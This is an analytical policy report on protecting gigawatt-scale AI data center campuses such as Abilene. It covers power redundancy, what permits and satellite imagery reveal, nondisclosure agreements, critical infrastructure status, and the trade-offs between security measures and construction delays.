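The strongest argument for on-site power is that two independent supplies rarely fail together. Suppose each of the twelve turbines in the example is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. Fewer than nine would be available about 0.22% of the time, or 20 hours a year. Suppose also that a grid connection able to carry the whole campus is down for 9 hours a year. If the two supplies are independent, both would fall short at the same time for just over a minute a year.

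Shared controls can eliminate most of that advantage. If one bad update to the site power controller cut off both supplies for four hours once a decade, the average loss would be 24 minutes a year, about 20 times as much. Turbines that share a gas pipeline can also fail together. Separate controls and a second source of fuel can improve reliability more than a thirteenth turbine.

Simonovich and Beato say most data centers aim for at least 12 hours of backup power and water, while an on-site plant can run a campus indefinitely if fuel keeps arriving. They also recommend planned switches to backup power so that staff learn how the systems behave together. At a campus like Abilene, which has both gas and grid power, such a drill would show whether each supply can carry its planned load.

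The Stargate sites will eventually offer a useful comparison of on-site and grid power, because some rely on gas, some on the grid and Abilene on both. Their operators could publish the hours of computing lost to power problems each year, sorted by cause: grid faults, fuel shortages, broken equipment, control errors and attacks. If the sites with their own plants lost fewer hours even after counting control errors and attacks, on-site power would have made them more resilient. But most of these campuses won't be finished until 2028, and successful attacks may be too rare to show up in a few years of records.

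Operators could test the plant's security by hiring testers to try to send a harmless command to a spare controller, first from a vendor's remote account and then from the server network. They could also switch off the site power controller during a planned drill and measure how long the crew takes to restore power by hand. If the testers could reach several turbines from one account, or the crew couldn't restore power before the batteries ran out, the campus would be less resilient than one would expect from its number of turbines.

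## What permits, filings and satellite images reveal

A campus that burns gas on site needs an air permit, and the application, which is usually public, shows how many turbines the owner plans to run. Other records give the size, cost and schedule of the buildings, and satellite images show the work in progress. Open-source intelligence, the knowledge assembled from such public material, makes a gigawatt campus practically impossible to hide, though an owner can still conceal much of what happens inside.

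### Why the records are public

| Source | Why it is public | What it usually shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Neighbors breathe the exhaust | Number and size of generators, owner, planned buildings | Backup generators may cover only part of the load |
| Building filing | Officials check the design | Floor area, cost, expected completion | Schedules slip |
| Tax agreement | The public gives up revenue | Promised investment and jobs | Promises are often minimums |
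| Utility records | Other customers may share the cost | Requested power, new substations | The customer may never use all of it |
| Company statement | Investors and customers want news | Chips, power, opening dates | It may be advertising |
| Satellite image | Nobody on the ground has to agree | Roofs, chillers, generators, progress | It shows nothing indoors |

Air permits are especially useful for estimating power. Even a data center on the grid normally needs one, because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes adding up the generators' capacity to estimate the site's peak load. This method is becoming less reliable, because the largest AI data centers increasingly install far less backup than they would need to run everything.

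Some records exist for reasons unrelated to computing. Texas registers building projects to check whether disabled people will be able to use them, and one of those filings revealed the expected completion date of Building 2 at Abilene. Utilities can disclose even more. In 2024 the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, published a satellite image marking two substations serving Colossus, a data center of the AI company xAI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

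Coverage is patchy because some local governments put permits online and others don't. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* collects state bills, such as California's AB 1577, that would increase disclosure by making data centers report their energy and water use.

### From chillers to computing power

To tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse, Epoch AI's researchers look for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show when crews clear the land. Commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less show the individual fans on a chiller.

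The fans matter because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many servers a building can run. Epoch AI used specifications for hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

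The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's maximum power divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The cooling water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

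Epoch AI had better evidence of Abilene's power capacity than its cooling fans, because Crusoe had disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI counts about 1.8 kilowatts of server power per chip and adds 14% for other computing equipment. That gives 103 MW per building, which matches a figure from Crusoe, and 824 MW for all eight. One Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an older H100, so the campus's 400,000 chips equal roughly a million H100s.

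Epoch AI estimates each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so the $31.2 billion estimate for Abilene is not independent evidence of the campus's size.

Total power was less certain. Six estimates, some based on company reports and others on the cooling and chip calculations, ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for the campus. The highest estimate would put the campus at 1.5 GW.

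### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin, the true value behind an estimate of 824 MW could be between about 590 and 1,150 MW. That is a wide range for an investor comparing two companies, but it would hardly matter to someone deciding whether a campus is worth attacking.

The researchers' cooling calculation gave between 77% and 118% of the reference values, which came from other evidence such as the number of chips. They had already adjusted the calculation using some of that evidence, so it may be less accurate at new sites. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

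Oracle provided a later check in September 2026, when it put the six finished buildings at Abilene at 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. Epoch AI notes that Crusoe had already reported that number, so the agreement mainly shows that two partners in one project use the same figure, and it is little evidence of how well anyone can measure a campus from space.

The dates are a better test, and Epoch AI did less well on them. On April 17, 2026, it counted four working buildings at Abilene and expected the campus to be complete by the end of September. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI then changed its date for the third and fourth buildings to late May and its completion date for the campus to November 1. The buildings had looked finished from above, but it is hard to tell from a satellite image whether the servers inside are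 running.

Other trackers can reach different conclusions. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 GW, while the research company SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. The two lists may measure slightly different things. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably small. Some Amazon buildings also have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment that satellite images could show.

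### What a foreign state would learn

Satellite images and filings reliably show a campus's location, approximate scale and rough schedule. They normally don't show guard routines, alarm settings or computer network layout. Good commercial images show fences and entrances, so an owner gains nothing by treating their positions as secret.

The interior is mostly hidden, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Permit applications can also include blueprints. A builder can do little to prevent the images, but an agency can remove floor plans from the public copy of an application without hiding how much the turbines will pollute.

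A capable state learns little from a satellite image on a research group's website, because its own satellites can photograph the same site, probably more often and in more detail. Private buyers are catching up. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that takes heat images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. Such images might show which halls are running, something Epoch AI got wrong in April.

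A state can learn more from documents than from its satellites. Permits may describe buildings before construction starts, and contracts may name the companies that will install the locks or service the turbines. A spy could use those names to choose whom to bribe or which supplier to hack. The state could probably find many of these names in job advertisements and company publicity, so withholding them would be more likely to slow it down than stop it.

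A spy would probably most like to know where a company keeps its best model, but none of the public records discussed here shows this. Epoch AI sometimes can't even determine which company uses a data center, or how much of it that company uses.

Public records help attackers without their own satellites more than those who have them. But anyone can see a campus of eight very large buildings from the road or for free on Google Earth, so hiding the permit would not have kept an angry resident from finding the substation.

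The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3112* (2025) shows how a legislature can protect sensitive details without withholding every record. The version a Senate committee approved 11 to 0 exempts cybersecurity measures for critical facilities from the public records law, along with network diagrams and software settings whose release would help someone break in. Its list of critical facilities includes power plants and substations but not data centers, so it would protect a campus's turbines more clearly than its servers. The bill has no exemption for a facility's size or emissions.

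### Secrecy agreements with local officials

The most common way to keep a project quiet is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which officials promise not to discuss it. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA. In Wisconsin, NDAs covered four of seven major projects, and some officials knew about the plans more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). Several state and local officials also signed NDAs for a project in Louisiana, where some residents objected (Hawkins, 2026, *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals*).

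Developers say secrecy helps them avoid breaking insider trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments are wrapped in secrecy*. A company may also fear that landowners will raise their prices or that a competitor will take the site. These are ordinary business reasons, and some are good. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against corporate power, argues that Google, Meta and Amazon use nondisclosure agreements to limit public input into deals that taxpayers often subsidize.

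Neither side's case has much to do with protecting servers. An NDA hides a project while there is nothing on the land to steal or damage, and it usually becomes pointless once the cranes arrive. A 12-month agreement that began when crews started clearing the land would expire about four months before a typical building began operating. Concealing which company will use the site could have some security value, because a protester or spy may be interested in a particular company, but that secret is hard to keep for years with thousands of workers on the site.

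Developers can use a code name for a project or buy the land through a shell company to keep the real buyer's name off the paperwork, but neither method hides a project very reliably. In Hermantown, Minnesota, an environmental group's records request produced hundreds of pages of correspondence about "Project Loon", some of it more than a year old, Route Fifty (2025) reported. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

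### New limits on secrecy

Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data center nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), but by August 21, 2026, only Delaware's had passed the legislature, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Business groups opposed the bills. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) forbids state agencies, counties and towns from signing NDAs that withhold information about data centers of 100 MW or more from the public. It passed the Senate 20 to 0 and the House 37 to 3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The governor signed it, according to an advocacy group's list, *Legislative Advocacy*.

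Pennsylvania's governor issued an executive order on August 18 prohibiting NDAs for data center projects, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) announced, though MeriTalk SLG specifies that the ban applies to agencies under the governor. According to Columbia Gorge News, developers may not use NDAs to withhold which company will occupy a site or where its power will come from, and those who don't comply lose a sales tax exemption and any path to state approval. A separate bill on NDAs passed the state House 171 to 31. Opponents argued that towns should decide for themselves whether to sign NDAs, Audacy reported.

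A 2026 Florida law lets cities and counties sign NDAs with technology companies for up to 12 months, according to WUSF (2026). State law already let a company considering a move to Florida request 12 months of confidentiality, then a 12-month extension. The new law ends that extension for data centers, the law firm Carlton Fields explains. A companion bill, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 1118* (2026), would have created a records exemption for data center plans, but it died in March.

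Other proposals concentrate on enforcement or on the moment of decision:

- A North Dakota bill would make a company that signs an NDA with an agency ineligible for that agency's permits, and the agency could revoke a permit if it discovered the NDA later, according to News From The States.
- A bill introduced in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) would stop public agencies from promising data centers more confidentiality than state law already allows.
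- In Pima County, Arizona, NDAs expire 90 days before a public body votes on the project, the AI Now Institute reports.

Pima County's rule seems the best compromise. A company can negotiate for land in private, and residents still get three months to read the plans while their objections can affect the outcome. The Kentucky approach would work well alongside it, because legislators would decide in public which security details deserve protection, instead of leaving that to a confidential contract.

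Limits on satellite images would achieve less. The US government can restrict what American satellite companies photograph, but Epoch AI also buys images from Europe's Airbus and uses Sentinel-2, which belongs to a European program. A limit on American companies alone would not affect those sources or a rival state's own satellites. An owner could put more equipment under a roof, but would still have to release the heat from a gigawatt of electricity outside the building.

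### Who uses the information

Residents need early information because a hearing is useless to them once officials have settled the deal. They can also use it to check whether a company keeps its promises on pollution. xAI had applied for a permit for 15 gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Finding this discrepancy required comparing the application with the photographs. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and regulators approved 15 permanent ones that July. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

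Investors also have reason to check what companies announce. In April 2025 the Gulf developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structure of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but an investor who relied on the announcement would have expected the site to open too soon.

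Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists investors among the hub's intended audiences, along with the public, researchers and policymakers. Epoch AI's researchers also study Chinese sites, and its *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data center at Horinger. The researchers rely more on satellite images where permits are unavailable, so a country that publishes its permits gives rivals an earlier view of its plans than it may get of theirs. This is a fair argument for withholding some technical attachments, but a weak one for hiding whole projects from nearby residents.

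### Checking international agreements

Belfield's plan for verifying an international AI agreement relies on satellites to follow the construction of large sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry more about small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 MW, which is roughly as much as 5,500 American homes and about 1/200 of what Abilene draws. A state could probably hide one. Twenty such clusters, linked by fast connections, might together carry out a training run that needs 100,000 chips.

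Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend following the chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and monitoring data centers as a second check, with satellite images as only one part of the monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a nuclear facility with its drawings and visit during construction to check for hidden rooms. At an AI campus, inspectors would look for space that could hold undeclared chips. They would need the floor plans, which a local agency should keep out of its public files, so the owner would have to show inspectors the plans in confidence.

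Better security could make inspections more useful. Scher and Thiergart, who also co-leads the SL5 Task Force, suggest keeping a model's weights inside a few well-protected data centers and monitoring those centers closely, because nobody can monitor how people use a model once copies have leaked. But they advise governments against putting AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities. A base's commander would have good reason to turn away foreign inspectors, even though the base might offer the strongest guards available.

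## Critical infrastructure status and protection by the state

The least the state can offer an AI campus is designation as critical infrastructure, which American law defines as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. Several groups want AI data centers to have this status in their own right. It brings advice, planning and shared intelligence, but no guards and few binding duties. The best-guarded site the state can offer may be a military base.

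After Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026, the debate turned to what protection a government must give private facilities that another state wants to destroy. The American Security Project describes this attack as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. Neither better fences and firewalls nor a new legal status would have stopped the drones.

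### What the status brings

The current American system is based on the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), known as NSM-22, which President Biden signed that April. The system covers 16 sectors, from dams to financial services, and at least one federal agency, called a sector risk management agency, leads security work with each sector. The Energy Department leads for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, leads or shares the lead in ten sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

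A lead agency is its sector's everyday contact in the federal government. Every two years it assesses the sector's main risks and writes a plan for reducing them. It also exchanges intelligence with owners and gives them technical help, but under NSM-22 the owners keep "primary responsibility" for protecting their own sites.

The practical benefits of critical infrastructure status include help after an incident, security software and real-time intelligence about threats, often for free, according to Johnson (2026), *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. CISA also has advisers who assess physical security. A company as large as Oracle or Microsoft can hire its own advisers but can't buy the same intelligence from a private firm, so the intelligence is probably the most valuable benefit to it.

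Under the White House memorandum, lead agencies can develop minimum security requirements only "consistent with their authorities". If those authorities fall short, the agencies have to ask Congress for more. The American Security Project overstates their power when it says they have the authority to set minimum requirements.

Pipelines and chemical plants also show how much security requirements depend on laws separate from critical infrastructure status. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipelines for years but relied on voluntary standards. It issued binding orders only after a ransomware attack in 2021 disrupted fuel supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. Chemical plants had to follow federal anti-terrorism rules until the program expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Chemicals are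 still one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but the security measures are now voluntary.

### Where data centers stand in December 2026

Data centers are not a critical infrastructure sector of their own, but parts of a campus fall within several existing sectors. Its servers fit best in information technology, its outside cables in communications, its power plant in energy and its water supply in water. CISA leads the first two sectors, the Department of Energy leads energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency leads water. Lee observes that the government has mostly treated AI data centers as ordinary data centers, without separate cybersecurity requirements.

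Johnson still counted 16 critical infrastructure sectors in August 2026, and there has been no public sign of a 17th since. On November 26, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems, which does not itself add a sector.

The system that a new sector would join is changing. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 and gave states a larger role. The same month, his administration ended the legal arrangement that had let companies and agencies discuss weaknesses in confidence. It is unclear whether the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, is in place. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported on July 2 that CISA had established it, but twelve days later *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure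 security framework* (Geller, 2026) still described it as a proposal.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, calls for fewer advisory bodies and makes states and industry responsible for most of their own protection. It also rejects the idea that the federal government should be "the nation's default insurer". Emily Harding of CSIS suggested nearly the opposite after the Gulf strikes: a federal backup for insurance policies that exclude war. The strategy does not propose a critical infrastructure sector for data centers.

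CISA seems to be placing less emphasis on sectors. In March 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, argued against sticking rigidly to the designated lead agencies, CyberScoop reported. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he wants to concentrate on the "crown jewels", the particular systems whose loss would hurt the country most.

NSM-22 provides for "systemically important entities", which would get priority for information and help. A single campus or company might therefore get priority without the creation of a new critical infrastructure sector. In *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*, the law firm Wiley expects these entities to face more regulation too.

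The government also keeps a classified list of sites whose loss would be catastrophic. It had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the top category. Officials judge each candidate by likely deaths, economic loss, the length of any evacuation and the effect on national security. A gigawatt campus could plausibly qualify on economic loss alone. But CISA and others told government auditors that the list was of little use. An earlier database, which included petting zoos, had grown from 160 entries to 77,069 in three years.

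### The proposal for a 17th sector

The American Security Project wants President Trump to amend or replace NSM-22 and make AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. The sector would cover projects above the 100 MW threshold in his July 2025 permitting order.

CISA and NIST would then write minimum cybersecurity standards that take into account a site's size, its work, and how many others rely on the same power and water. The agencies sharing responsibility for a campus would have to map these dependencies together and run joint exercises in which testers play the attackers. The American Security Project suggests a House bill, H.R. 5927, as an alternative route. By its own description, however, that bill would extend emergency industrial powers to AI projects rather than create a critical infrastructure sector.

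In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed a broader sector that would include model weights, chips and companies that develop AI, as well as data centers. CISA would again lead the cybersecurity work. An advantage of this proposal is that it explicitly covers model weights, which a thief would most want to copy. But ARI's definition covers organizations whose "primary purpose" is AI, so it is unclear whether Amazon or Microsoft would qualify. Officials could list every data center above 100 MW far more easily than they could apply this definition.

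### Objections and replies

One objection to a new sector is that existing ones overlap with it. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models will one day be covered, but perhaps through the information technology and telecommunications sectors. The space and cloud industries have also asked for their own designations, and he expects agencies to fight over who leads on AI. The American Security Project counters that each existing agency sees only part of a campus, so nobody is in charge when a water failure shuts down the chillers and then the servers.

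Making data centers a subsector of information technology would meet both concerns, and the government would not need to choose a new lead agency. Elections are already a subsector of government facilities, with their own council and specialist advisers at CISA, and data centers could have the same arrangement. In February 2025 an association of state election officials praised the services they got through the elections subsector, according to the Congressional Research Service.

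The shortage of staff is harder to answer. Press reports in spring 2025 suggested that CISA could lose up to a third of its workforce. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was rebuilding and had given itself a year to review its services. Its new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, as *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) notes.

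Other lead agencies are also short of resources. Federal auditors found in 2023 that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for tracking whether its work with its sector was effective. The American Security Project acknowledges the problem and asks for more money and staff for CISA. These resources matter more than the designation, because without staff the agency could do little for the sector beyond sending it information.

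Owners may also object to the cost and the delay. The American Security Project estimates that the additional cyber and physical defenses needed by 2030 will cost $2 billion or more, which is small beside Epoch AI's $31.2 billion estimate for Abilene alone. But it bases that figure on a general guide to data center costs, so the figure is little better than a guess. Joining a voluntary partnership takes mainly staff time, while mandatory standards would cost more and could come too late. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the American Security Project still described the detailed requirements as forthcoming, and builders can complete two buildings one after the other in that time.

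That reporting law covers only cyber incidents, so creating a new sector would not oblige anyone to report physical intrusions. Congress would have to write a new requirement for those. Large operators may have to report cyber incidents even without a new sector, because CISA's 2024 draft rule would cover most big companies in any existing sector.

The status could even lead owners to do less to protect their campuses. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study in which many owners of critical infrastructure believed that the government would, or should, cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack. Owners who are told that their campus is vital to the nation may likewise expect the government to guard it. Minimum standards would counter that expectation, but a president can't impose them just by amending a memorandum. Creating a subsector now, then passing a short law that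 requires reports of intrusions and sets a few basic standards, would probably achieve more than creating a 17th sector without those requirements.

### Britain's designation

In September 2024 the British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, the first such designation since space and defense in 2015. Ministers promised a team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordination with the emergency services during an incident. The designation itself imposed no new legal duties, and following the existing official guidance on fences, access and data halls remained voluntary.

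The government proposed the duties in a separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it covers data centers with at least 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. The communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them, and the largest fines would reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these duties need further regulations before they take effect.

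The European Union acted earlier. Its 2022 NIS2 directive requires member states to regulate data center companies, among other businesses, and sets similar reporting deadlines.

Britain's threshold is a hundredth of the one the American Security Project suggests. It suits the protection of hospitals and banks that rely on many small sites, but it would be a poor way to identify sites that hold valuable model weights. The bill also deals mainly with computer systems, so the regulator is concerned with walls and guards only as far as they protect those systems. The government has not promised armed protection.

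### Stronger forms of protection

A state can do much more than advise the owner of an AI campus on security. Its options differ most in who pays, who may use force and how much control the owner keeps.

| Form of protection | Who pays | Who may use force | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector status | The owner, with some free federal services | Police, and private guards within state law | Very little |
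| Nuclear-style license | The owner, who also pays fees to the regulator | The owner's armed guards, then police | The right to operate without an approved security plan |
| Federal land | Mostly the owner, as a tenant | The owner's guards, backed by federal guards or base police | Ownership of the land and some control over who enters |
| Military protection | Mostly taxpayers | The armed forces, against an attack on the country | Some independence, and perhaps protection as a civilian site in war |

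#### Nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry has the most developed system of private protection. The industry's security duties come from licensing law, not from its status as critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security is the lead federal agency for the nuclear sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, decides how plants must defend themselves.

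The NRC's "design basis threat" defines the attacker that each owner must show its plant could defeat. This is a well-trained, armed group that may use explosives, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks and may have help from an insider. The exact numbers and weapons are secret. Long-standing rules require at least ten armed responders on site at all times. These responders may use deadly force to defend themselves or others, and in other circumstances that state or federal law allows.

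At least once every three years, the NRC stages mock attacks. A trained team tries to reach equipment whose loss could release radiation, and guards with simulated weapons try to stop them. If the attackers win, the owner has to correct the weakness. The guards know roughly when the exercise will happen, so it is easier to defend against than a real attack. These requirements may soon change, because President Trump told the commission in May 2025 to rewrite many of its rules, including those on security, by November 2026.

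Keeping ten responders on duty around the clock would take about 47 people, allowing for leave and training. If each person cost $150,000 a year, the team would cost about $7 million a year. A separate team for each of eight buildings would cost about $56 million a year, which is less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of what Abilene cost to build, so money is not the main obstacle.

The obstacle is that a regulator would need the legal power to refuse a campus permission to operate. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that power because an accident or attack at a reactor could harm people for miles around. The Congressional Research Service observes that governments tend to prefer mandates where the harm could be catastrophic and the public is worried about it. A stolen model might also do catastrophic harm, but legislators can't picture that as easily as a meltdown.

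RAND's security levels could serve as the defined threat, and a campus's license could specify the level it has to meet. Mock attacks would transfer especially well because they test guards, alarms and doors together. But NRC rules exempt nuclear plants from preparing for attacks by an enemy of the United States and leave that defense to the government. A campus with nuclear-style guards would still need someone else to deal with drones like Iran's.

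In Britain, an armed police force called the Civil Nuclear Constabulary guards civil nuclear sites. Nuclear companies largely fund it, and a 2023 law allows it to work at other kinds of site with the government's consent. If it guarded a data center, the company would not have to run its own armed force. This might suit a public unused to armed private guards, but American owners have no national equivalent to hire.

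#### Campuses on federal land

The same July 2025 order that sped up permits required the departments of Defense, Energy and the Interior to find land for data centers. The Energy Department chose four of its sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases.

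The developer would pay for the campus as well as rent. Section 2667 of title 10, the law under which the military usually leases land, requires rent of at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. The lease must let the military cancel at any time, unless the military decides otherwise. Lenders would be very unlikely to put up billions of dollars for a campus whose lease could be canceled at any time, so a developer would surely ask for an exception. In exchange, the government could insist on security conditions.

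Federal land appeals to those who want binding rules mainly because the government, as landlord, can write vetting, inspections and incident reports into a lease without waiting for Congress to create a regulator. President Biden's order, since revoked, took the same approach.

A base can also check visitors against federal criminal records and terrorist watchlists, which would solve part of the vetting problem. But these checks could create long lines at the gate, since few bases are used to admitting thousands of construction workers every morning.

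Being located on a military base guarantees a campus little protection by itself. The parcel may lie outside the guarded part of the base, on a public road, and the tenant would normally have to protect its own buildings. Base police can arrest trespassers, but they have other duties. Before signing, a developer should therefore find out who would respond to an alarm, how quickly, and whether the lease obliges them to respond.

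Moving a campus to a military base would also affect its neighbors. Trespassing on a base is a federal crime, and local officials have less say over what happens there. A developer may value the reduced local control more than the protection of military guards.

#### Military protection

Soldiers do not normally guard private property in the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of federal troops to enforce civilian law, so a company can't have the Army arrest copper thieves. Governors have more freedom to use the National Guard, and several posted Guard members at nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Such deployments are expensive and usually temporary, so they are better suited to responding to a specific warning than to protecting a campus for its 20-year life.

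Under the White House memorandum, the Defense Department assesses and advises on risks to infrastructure the military depends on, including privately owned sites. It also "supports defense of critical infrastructure" as part of its national mission, but neither role commits it to putting air defenses around a data center.

Protecting a campus against missiles and large drones would cost far more than hiring guards. A Patriot air defense battery with its missiles costs around $1 billion. The United States could afford one for a single campus, but batteries are scarce, and commanders would have to take it from troops, cities or allies. Cheaper interceptors make more sense against drones. Police powers to stop small drones do not address large drones or missiles. For a site in Texas, the best military protection is probably still the distance to any enemy and the threat of retaliation.

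State protection is weaker abroad. Stargate campuses are planned or under way in several other countries, including Norway and Japan. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the US government owes such a privately owned site or who is liable if an attack disrupts it. The host country controls the airspace and decides what its air defenses cover. A company should settle these questions with the host before construction, because it will have much less bargaining power once the chips have arrived.

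Military protection may also make an attack on a campus more likely. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Iranian state media used the possibility of American military work at Amazon's sites to justify hitting them. Placing a campus on a base, or running military systems beside civilian ones, would strengthen that argument. An operator could reduce the risk by keeping military work at separate sites, although an enemy may not believe the work is separate or may not care.

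### The missing standards and the defense study

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers and assigned the work to the defense and intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. In June 2026 the American Security Project reported that the standards had not been produced. The following month NIST published its draft analysis, a step toward a standard for sites that expect attacks from capable states. No finished version was public in early December. Agencies may have classified requirements for their own use, but commercial developers can't design buildings to meet them without being allowed to read them.

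Congress also ordered the Defense Department, in Section 1543 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, to study how to deter adversaries from cyberattacks on American defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. The study is due this month. The department may classify much of it, and it need not cover drones, saboteurs or private campuses without military customers.

Section 1513 of the same act may affect companies sooner. It directs the department to write a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, and to apply it through contracts. A developer that wants military business would have to meet those requirements whether or not data centers become the 17th sector. Developers without such contracts could ignore them, even if their model weights are equally valuable.

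## What security costs in time and what speed costs in security

An owner can protect a campus better than any law or contract requires, but the extra protection takes money and sometimes delays the opening. On a campus as expensive as Abilene, even a short delay can cost more than employing guards for a year.

### What a day of delay costs

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene will cost $31.2 billion. Spread evenly over five years, a rough guess at how long AI chips stay competitive, that is about $520 million a month, or $17 million a day. At $80,000 each, 400 guards, enough to staff about 85 posts around the clock, would cost $32 million a year, about as much as two days of delay.

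The $17 million figure applies if all eight buildings open late and the servers are already there, paid for and idle. An owner who expects a delay can schedule the servers for later or send them to another site, leaving only the buildings and their power and cooling equipment unused. The last row below is for this case, with the buildings and equipment assumed to make up a quarter of the cost and last 20 years.

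| What stands idle | Cost of one day | Delay that costs as much as 400 guards for a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campus, with servers | $17 million | 2 days |
| One building, with servers | $2.1 million | 15 days |
| The whole campus, before the servers arrive | $1.1 million | 30 days |

In every row of the table, guards cost little compared with a security measure that delays the opening, especially if the owner learns about the measure late. Delay may cost even more than the table shows, because the table leaves out any profit the computing would have earned.

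The same numbers give a rough test of when a delay is worth accepting. At the site that Harris and Harris visited, the head of security thought recovery from an attack would take at least six months. Six idle months at Abilene would cost about $3.1 billion. Opening a month late would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of such an attack by about 17 percentage points. For a two-day delay, one point would be enough. The test excludes stolen weights, injured workers and customers who lose service, so it shows what an owner might accept in its own interest, not what would be best for everyone.

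### Protections that can wait and protections that can't

| Protection | When to settle it | What makes it hard to add later |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Years before delivery | The supplier has finished the design |
| Distance from roads, position of buildings | Before crews clear the land | Nobody can move a finished building |
| Choice of contractors and suppliers | Before signing contracts | They have already seen the drawings |
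| Separate controls for power and servers | Before ordering equipment | Engineers have to rewire systems in use |
| Protected cable routes | Before crews fill the trenches | Crews have to dig beside live cables |
| Radio shielding, double-door entrances | Before servers arrive | The hall may have to close |
| Cameras, guards, badges, software | At almost any time | Usually little |

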